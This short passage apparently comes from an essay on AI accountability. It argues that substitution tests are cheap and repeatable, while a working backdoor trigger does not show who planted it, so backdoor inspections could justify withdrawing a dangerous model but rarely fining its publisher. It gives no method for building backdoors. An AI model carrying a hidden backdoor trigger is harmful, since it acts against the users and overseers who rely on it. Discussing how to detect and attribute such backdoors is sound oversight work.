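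This reply is fairly convincing for substitution, because the tests cost little to run and both sides can repeat them. It is less convincing for backdoors, because a working trigger doesn't show who planted the backdoor. For now, backdoor inspections could justify withdrawing a dangerous model, but they would rarely justify fining its publisher.
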